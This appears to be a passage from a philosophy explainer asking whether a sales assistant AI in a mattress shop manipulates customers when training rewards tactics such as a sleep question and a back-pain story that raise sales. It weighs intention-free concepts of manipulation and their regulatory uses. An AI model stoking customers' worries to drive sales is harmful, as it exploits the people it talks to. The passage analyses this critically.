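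The assistant in the mattress shop meets the condition without any plan. It asks about sleep because conversations with that question led to more sales. But honest advice might also become more frequent because it sells, so meeting the condition isn't enough to make the assistant a manipulator. The influence must also be of the wrong kind, such as making customers worry about their backs more than they have reason to. To find out, we would need to know what training rewarded and how the conversations affect people, and possibly only a company has that information.

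#### Influence without a manipulator

The last option is to accept that people can be under manipulative influence even when nobody, and perhaps nothing, is manipulating them. Allen Wood defends something like this for advertising and the free market, which he thinks undermine people's choices without having a state of mind. On his view, the institution itself manipulates people, with no person behind it. Pepp and colleagues would accept such cases only if the institution has the relevant features partly because those features influence people, as when advertisers keep using jingles because jingles make people buy.

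In the mattress shop case, people who think that manipulation always requires an intention can also treat "the assistant manipulates its customers" as loose talk, as when we say that a thermometer tells us the temperature. Pepp and colleagues consider this a possible view. The loose talk could still be useful if it leads us to examine the harm and ask who should answer for it.

They tentatively prefer to ask which concept of manipulation would serve us best. If we want to find and stop repeated sources of bad influence, a concept that leaves out intentions has clear advantages. It covers people, institutions and machines, and regulators don't have to make fallible judgements about anyone's state of mind. The EU's ban already partly takes this approach. But such a concept may fit Tom's case less well. Part of his complaint is that Vera, whom he trusted, was trying to get him out, and a customer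 has no such complaint against the assistant.

Defining manipulation without reference to intentions also doesn't settle whether it belongs to single acts or whole strategies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the shop's conversations end in a sale. Neither the question about sleep nor the story about back pain changes that rate alone, but using both raises it to 30%. If the assistant at first uses each in half of its conversations, independently, 20% of conversations with the question lead to a sale, compared with 10% of those without it. Training will therefore favour the question, although it raises sales only in conversations that also contain the story.

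The story and the question together meet Pepp and colleagues' proposed condition, because the assistant uses the pair partly for its effect on customers. Whether the question alone meets it depends on whether we count the effect it has alongside the story as the question's own. A defender of the context claim will count it and call the question manipulative in those conversations. Someone who thinks manipulation belongs first to the series will say the assistant asks the question because of what the two messages do together.
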